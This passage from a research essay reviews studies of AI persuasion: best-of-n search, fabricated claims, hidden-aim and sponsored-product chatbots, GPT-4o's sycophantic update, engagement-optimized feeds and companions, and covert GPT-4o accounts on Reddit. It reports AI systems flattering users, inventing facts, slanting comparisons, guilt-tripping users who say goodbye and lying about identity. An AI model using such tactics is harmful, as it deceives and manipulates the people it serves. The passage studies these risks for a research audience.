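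Telling a model to lie didn't help either. When the researchers instructed the larger Llama model to use fabricated information, its persuasive effect was 0.73 points smaller than with the ordinary instruction to use facts, a difference that could be chance. But the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test reveals little about a persuader that lies freely. The researchers also compared conditions with the same total number of claims and found no sign that those with more inaccurate claims persuaded better. In the first experiment, those conditions persuaded much worse. However, the smallest models in that experiment were both the least accurate and the least persuasive, which would produce that pattern even if individual falsehoods were persuasive.

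Lies, then, may be a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause, but a large one. When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, against fewer than ten with other instructions, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. At 25 and 10 claims, the voter would hear about twice as many true claims and more than four times as many false ones. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell by 10 to 14 points under the same instruction. Accuracy probably fell because a model has a limited supply of relevant facts about a policy. The models were told to give new information that the listener was unlikely to know, and a model that runs short can invent some, much as the trained Old Bailey prosecutors did.

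Similarly, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive and 12.5 points less accurate than the August 2024 version. OpenAI changed the model's training between the two versions without disclosing how, so nobody outside the company can tell how strongly each was optimized. The difference does show that changes in ordinary training can matter more than a deliberate search through twelve replies.

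### The most persuasive combination

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what a campaign could achieve by combining the best model, instructions, personalization and training. They fitted a statistical model to predict the effect of each combination, using separate data for the prediction and the test. They then examined the 500 conversations from the combinations with the highest predicted effects.

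| | Average conversation | Most persuasive combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Effect on people who initially disagreed | 15.2 points | 26.1 points |
| Factual claims | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Inaccurate claims | 16.0% | 30.0% |

A voter would hear about 15.8 accurate claims per conversation, up from 4.7, and 6.8 inaccurate ones, up from 0.9.

Choosing these conversations is a form of optimization for effect, like a campaign testing many sets of instructions and keeping the best. The 500 make up about 0.7% of the eligible conversations, or roughly 5 nats of selection. But the comparison mixes different models and instructions, so the rise from 16% to 30% doesn't measure how inaccuracy grows as one model searches harder.

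The study's only evidence on that question comes from its search results, and selecting each reply from twelve or twenty candidates is weak optimization. At twelve per reply, a conversation with seven selected replies draws 84 candidates. A trick that turned up once in 100,000 candidates would appear in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, far too rarely to affect the study's averages. The study therefore provides good evidence about common falsehoods but almost none about rare, highly effective tricks.

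If the persuasiveness of replies follows a normal distribution and the reward model stays equally reliable, the best of twelve replies would be 1.6 standard deviations above average, and the best of 1,000 would be 3.2. Searching 1,000 candidates would then add roughly 4.6 points instead of 2.3. The gain could be smaller, because the reward model's errors would matter more, or much larger, if the distribution has a heavy tail. The researchers also had the reward model choose only among replies written under the same instructions, and they think searching across instructions would do better.

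### Outtalking the experts

AI can write persuasive messages without searching through candidate replies. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary commercial models that were told to use facts, with no reward model choosing among their replies. The models competed with skilled people to persuade the same audience. In the first two experiments, a conversation with AI had an effect of about 13.9 points.

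| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, averaged eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In a later experiment, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims but weren't clearly more persuasive, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

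The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points either way, when the researchers instructed it to write messages about as long as the debaters' and delayed them to match the debaters' pace. Its messages normally averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters had written about 54 words in 95 seconds. Under these limits, the AI's factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Listeners' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were fell by nearly 12 points on a 100-point scale, about twice as much as their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood.

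Limiting length and speed reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points, more than search added in any of the earlier tests. An operator or regulator worried about persuasion might therefore achieve more by limiting how much a chatbot can say than by limiting how many drafts it considers. However, the two studies used different models, which makes the comparison less certain. The limit also changed length and speed together, so it isn't clear which of the two mattered more.

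It is harder to say whether all this information gives people reasons to change their minds. Hackenburg and colleagues list three ways in which more claims could persuade. Each claim might add a little weight to the case, as a good reason should. A longer list might be more likely to contain the one argument that appeals to a particular listener. Or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case without examining the claims.

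The second possibility resembles best-of-n, except that the listener does the selecting. A voter who hears 37 claims and remembers the one that impressed her most has heard something like the best of 37, even if the chatbot sent its first draft. Like a draft selected from many, one convincing claim out of 37 is only weak evidence that the chatbot is right, and limiting the number of drafts would not change this.

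Some of the findings point to the third possibility, which would make volume an exploit. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Listeners hardly noticed the inaccuracies. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. The s in the earlier threshold, which is the share of exploits that listeners catch, must therefore have been low for false statistics. Long, fast messages may lower s further by leaving listeners less time to think of objections.

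Neither study settles whether false claims persuade as well as true ones, because the researchers didn't vary accuracy on its own. They would need to give every listener the same number of claims, vary how many were true from one listener to another, and see whether the effect changed. If false claims persuade just as well, listeners' responses don't reward accuracy, and it depends entirely on how someone trains and instructs the model.

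A small part of AI's effect lasted. When the researchers surveyed people again five to ten months later, it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. AI's effect didn't fade faster than the humans' did, though one might expect it to if people had accepted AI's claims with less thought. This is mild evidence against the idea that sheer volume had overwhelmed people.

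In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Claude raised donations by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for the canvassers. When people received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

### Strong optimization without arguments

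The clearest experiments on strong optimization against people use simple games rather than messages. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Human Decision-Making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a neural network to imitate how people choose in these games. They used reinforcement learning to train a second network, the adversary, to steer the imitation's choices, then had the adversary play against real people. Training against the imitation gave the adversary far more attempts than any experiment with people could.

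In one game, people repeatedly chose between two options, each of which sometimes gave a reward. The adversary controlled when each option produced a reward, but it had to assign the same number of rewards to both, so neither was better overall. People still chose the option the adversary steered them toward about 70% of the time. In another game, people had to press a key for one symbol and hold back for another, and the adversary ordered the symbols so that people made more mistakes. In a third, an adversary that handled people's investments learned either to earn as much as possible for itself or to split the money evenly, depending on which goal the researchers gave it.

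Later work compared this kind of optimization with human intuition. *Behavior Engineering Using Quantitative Reinforcement Learning Models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) describes a competition to design reward schedules that would push people toward one of two options. The most successful schedule came from a quantitative model of how people choose, beating schedules that researchers had designed from general psychological principles.

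These results show that people have predictable weaknesses, that a system can find them by practising on a model, and that what it finds works on real people. This transfer from model to people matters for the Old Bailey experiment and others like it, where every listener was a model. It makes it more plausible that a persuader trained against a good imitation of voters would learn tricks that work on voters.

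But the games can't show whether stronger search favors exploits over reasons, because they contain no reasons to find. In the first game, the two options pay equally often, so there is no good argument for choosing one over the other. The adversary controls only the timing of the rewards, so it can succeed only by exploiting how people learn from recent payoffs. In the terms of the earlier model, the share of exploits is 100% at every rank, however hard the system searches. In a political conversation, a search might also find a real reason, such as the decisive fact about the clause in the bill. To test which kind of message stronger search favors, researchers would have to give the system access to both exploits and reasons, then count how often it chose each as the search got harder.

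Choosing between two options in these games is also very different from forming a belief about immigration. A player makes a hundred or so quick choices with little at stake and no reason to reflect, while a voter can take a week, ask a friend or look something up.

### Changing the instructions

Two other experiments show how much an operator can achieve by giving the model a different goal, without any search. In *Human Decision-Making Is Susceptible to AI-Driven Manipulation* (Sabour and colleagues, 2025), 233 people discussed financial and emotional decisions with one of three chatbots. One tried to help, one had a hidden aim of steering people toward a harmful option, and one had the same hidden aim plus psychological tactics. In the financial decisions, about 36% of people moved toward the harmful option with the helpful chatbot, compared with 62% with the hidden-aim chatbot and 60%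 with the one that was also given tactics. The explicit tactics did not increase the share of people who moved toward the harmful option, much as in the political experiments.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book using a search page or a chatbot. A randomly chosen fifth of the books were sponsored. When the chatbot only listed these books first, 27% of people chose one. When it had instructions to promote them, 61% did. Adding a "Sponsored" label and a warning made no clear difference. Instructing the chatbot to hide the persuasion lowered the figure to 41%, still well above the 27% for listing alone.

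Choosing the sponsored books at random partly substitutes for the known answer in debate experiments. The sponsored books were on average no better than the rest, so the chatbot can't have reached 61% by telling people which books suited them best. Salvi and colleagues found outright fabrication in few of the sponsored descriptions. The tactics most closely associated with success were adding caveats to the other books and describing them in a perfunctory way. Nearly every sentence would pass a fact-check, but the overall comparison was slanted. Measuring exploits by counting inaccurate claims, as the political studies did, would miss most of this slant.

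Among people whose chatbot promoted books openly, fewer than a quarter reported noticing any bias. But people in this group were about as likely as anyone else to keep their book when offered a dollar instead, and most stood by that decision after the researchers told them which books were sponsored. They may therefore have lost very little. If they were wronged, it was mainly because the chatbot used their trust for someone else's benefit. This happened at n = 1, with no optimization beyond a change in the chatbot's instructions.

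## Evidence from deployed systems

Companies that run popular products have far more data than any laboratory on how people react to messages. They mostly select for approval, clicks or time spent rather than for a particular belief, but their products show what happens when companies select messages by the reactions of ordinary users instead of study volunteers.

### More weight on approval

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

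OpenAI published two accounts of the episode. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that RL on ChatGPT combines several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The other changes involved memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself.

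An added signal can change a model's behavior without any harder search. Suppose a model chooses between two replies, and its reward is the primary score plus w times the approval score. The honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on approval, while the flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The flattering reply wins once w passes 0.5. If w starts at 0, two changes that each effectively add 0.3 to it would look harmless when tested separately, but the flattering reply would win when they were combined.

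OpenAI's tests missed the problem partly because they relied on the same kind of evidence as the new reward. Before release, the company gave the model to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old version. These users liked the new model, as one would expect if it had learned to win approval. The model also did well on the company's standard test sets, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

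The episode is good evidence that giving approval more weight can make a deployed model worse for its users, much as Williams and Carroll had found with simulated users. It is weaker evidence about optimization strength. OpenAI's accounts don't give the weights of the reward signals, the amount of training, the KL divergence from the earlier model or the rate of sycophantic replies before and after. The April update may have moved the model no further than earlier updates did, but in a worse direction. OpenAI also calls its explanation an early assessment, and it didn't report testing how much each change contributed.

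### Engagement and stated preference

To catch this kind of failure, researchers have to ask people about something other than what the system already optimizes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this for Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Twitter's algorithm ranked posts by predicted reactions such as replying, retweeting or lingering.

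In February 2023, a study recruited 806 American Twitter users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person. The study also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The second list is close to a base distribution, because nothing had selected its tweets for their effect. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from.

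| Engagement ranking compared with most recent tweets | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Whether the reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Whether the reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

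The last row matters most because it shows that the algorithm picked political tweets that people said they wanted less than the ones they would have seen without it. This suggests that some of the reactions it selected for came from weaknesses that people would not endorse on reflection. Anger alone doesn't show that the algorithm exploited anyone, since an angry tweet can contain a good reason to be angry.

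Milli and colleagues also ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by stated preference and kept the top ten. This list was less angry and partisan than the engagement ranking. But most of the fall in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents remained about as common. Ranking by stated preference can therefore replace one bias with another. A variant that broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side.

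The two rankings differ in how strongly they select, as well as in their objective. The ranking based on what people say they want kept ten tweets out of twenty, which can make each tweet at most twice as likely to appear (0.69 nats). Twitter's algorithm selected from a much larger pool. Some of the milder tone may therefore come from weaker selection, and a platform that searched its whole pool for what people say they want might find more extreme flattery of their views. But the engagement algorithm had already picked about half of the twenty tweets, so a fresh pool might have given a calmer list.

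Optimization had affected even the list of recent tweets, because the algorithm had influenced whom users followed and people may have learned to write what it promoted. The audit also covered only one point in time, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally. Milli and colleagues cite other research on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of ranking algorithms on political hostility over periods of up to three months.

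### Longer chats and more clicks

Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters, has published an unusually clear example of best-of-n in a live product. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on the app's conversations. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user answered it. At every turn, the app then generated four replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest (best-of-4), while a comparison group got the same chatbot without this selection.

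Best-of-4 is very weak optimization, at 0.64 nats per reply. It made conversations about 9% longer with a reward model trained on 125,000 examples and 50% longer with one trained on 24 million, although the second model also read more of each conversation, which accounted for part of the improvement. The best version in the study lengthened conversations by 70% and increased the share of users who came back by more than 30%.

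The effect on users grew more than fivefold while the number of drafts stayed at four. A regulator who capped the number of drafts would have seen no difference between those systems. This agrees with Aouad and colleagues' finding that the data used to train a reward model can limit the gain from search. Chai's users supplied more of that data every time they chatted.

Irvine and colleagues treat a longer conversation as a sign that the user is enjoying it, but people also stay when someone makes it hard to leave. The simplest scoring rule counts a reply as a success if the user answers it and a failure if the user leaves, so it penalizes a kind goodbye and rewards a reply that makes the user feel guilty enough to answer.

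Companion apps can respond manipulatively when a user says goodbye. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), researchers had a language model play the user, exchange a few messages with a companion and then say goodbye. They collected 200 responses to these goodbyes from each of six apps and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. These included implying that the user's departure would hurt the chatbot, pressing the user with questions, and carrying on as if nobody had said goodbye.

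The audit can't show that optimization produced these tactics. Chai fine-tuned its chatbot on novels, for example, and fictional characters often beg each other to stay, so a model could learn to plead before any selection for engagement. To find out whether that selection makes pleading more common, researchers would need to compare versions of the same companion with and without it.

The best field evidence in advertising comes from Meta. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) compares two models that suggest new wordings for an advertiser's text. One was trained to imitate a set of curated ads. The other had the same kind of training, followed by RL against a reward model that predicted which of two wordings would get more clicks. The reward model was trained on past ads that differed only in their text.

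Over ten weeks in 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to one model or the other. RL raised the share of views that led to a click from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative gain of 6.7%, with a margin of error from under 1% to 13%. Advertisers given the RL model also created 18.5% more ad variations.

These results show that RL on people's reactions can work outside the laboratory, but not whether the model gave people better reasons to click. Jiang and colleagues compared clicks and advertisers' use of the tool, but didn't report whether the new wording was more or less accurate. They used clicks because purchases were too rare to give a clean signal, so an ad that disappointed everyone who clicked on it would still count as a success. They also had to penalize length because the model tended to write ads that were too long.

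Several features probably kept the optimization mild. Training included a KL penalty and used only one round of past data, so the model never learned from reactions to its own ads. Advertisers could also reject any suggestion. But Facebook's delivery system then favored the variations that performed best, adding another round of selection that the training figures don't include.

### The missing effect on elections

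In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, written after the American midterm elections of November 2026, Tadepalli (2026) looked for signs that AI was changing votes and found almost none. We would expect such signs if AI can outdo expert canvassers in an experiment. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads. Republicans, who lost badly, spent about 90% of that. The polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, whereas successful AI ads should have helped Republicans beat their polls. Foreign influence operations have had little success either. In OpenAI's first report on groups that used its models, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread.

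The election results are weak evidence for this argument. Republicans might have lost by more without the ads, and the polls would already have included any voters the ads won early. AI-generated ads also differ from the conversations in the experiments, and their makers may not have selected them for how well they persuade.

Chatbots that text voters are a closer match. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a Democratic campaign in West Virginia sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people, or 1.7%, had a conversation with the chatbot. If each conversation shifted views by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, the average in the British experiments, the average shift among everyone texted would be 0.16 points. Nobody could detect a shift that small in an election that the polls missed by four points, so the lack of a visible effect doesn't rule out that the chatbots were as persuasive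 as they were in the laboratory.

This arithmetic favors the explanation Simon (2026) gives in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, thinks that persuading people is the easy part and getting their attention is hard. Campaigns have to win the attention that experimenters pay for. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter once the cost of reaching people is included, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving is useful to a campaign, but it is much smaller than the low price of generating text would suggest.

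Tadepalli adds that people who volunteer for experiments may hold their views less firmly and tend to trust the AI by default. If so, even the 1.7% who reply to a campaign would be harder to persuade than experimental subjects. Voters also hear from the other side, friends and the news, and the debate experiments give some reason to think that an opponent weakens misleading arguments. These explanations predict that each conversation has a smaller effect, whereas the attention explanation predicts too few conversations. A campaign could test the two kinds of explanation by randomly choosing which voters to text and surveying everyone afterward, including those who never replied.

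Another possibility is that hardly anyone has tried to optimize political chatbots for persuasion. The vendors CBS News interviewed were cautious. One restricts its chatbot to material the campaign supplies, and another has a second model check replies for errors. The second vendor also trained its chatbot in deep canvassing, a technique that made models less persuasive in the British experiments. However, the first vendor's system rates each voter's support from 0 to 100 during the conversation, and a campaign could use these ratings to train a reward model.

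In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research group Forethought, Linch (2026) also suspects that experiments don't bring out everything the models can do. But Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world impact, and guesses that AI is somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion, broadly defined to include building relationships and capturing attention.

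The article's best counterexample is a covert experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them. Researchers from Zurich had GPT-4o argue there through anonymous accounts, which reportedly ranked at the 98th percentile of users for changing minds. When OpenAI had paid raters judge the same model's arguments in an internal test, it reached only about the 78th percentile. The two figures measure different things, but the field result was clearly no weaker. The accounts also lied about their identities, with personas that included a rape victim and a trauma counselor. Persuasion carried over well to this forum, where getting people's attention wasn't a problem because users had asked for arguments.

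Some effects may go unnoticed. Meta needed almost 35,000 advertisers and random assignment to detect its 6.7% gain in clicks, and even then the result was only moderately certain. *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on testing methods, covers refusal tests, simulated users, expert attacks, chat logs and randomized trials on people. Of these, only chat logs record ordinary use, and the companies hold them.

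For political campaigns, scarce attention is probably the main explanation, because it can hide a large effect by itself. It offers little protection to users of assistants and companions, who open the app themselves and may talk for an hour. It also gives campaigns a reason to optimize their opening messages for replies, and the Twitter audit suggests that this could favor angry messages.

### Strength and objective change together

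None of these cases varies how hard a system is optimized while keeping the objective fixed. Companies rarely publish how hard they optimize, and their updates usually change other things too. OpenAI changed its reward, memory and data in one release. Meta compared training by imitation with RL on clicks, so its results can't show what twice as much RL on clicks would have done. Twitter's engagement ranking and the stated-preference list differed in both the score used to rank tweets and the number of tweets they chose from.

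The Chai study came closest to the right comparison because both groups used the same chatbot and only one received selected replies. The researchers measured how long people stayed and whether they returned, but not how the selected replies kept them there. The companion audit examined how replies kept people there, but it did not vary the selection.

A company could easily combine the two. It could randomly assign users to best-of-1, best-of-4 or best-of-16 sampling with one fixed reward model, then have people who don't know the setting check whether replies to goodbyes pressure the user to stay. If 5% of best-of-1 replies did so and selection doubled that rate, about 435 replies from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An app with millions of users gets that many goodbyes within minutes.
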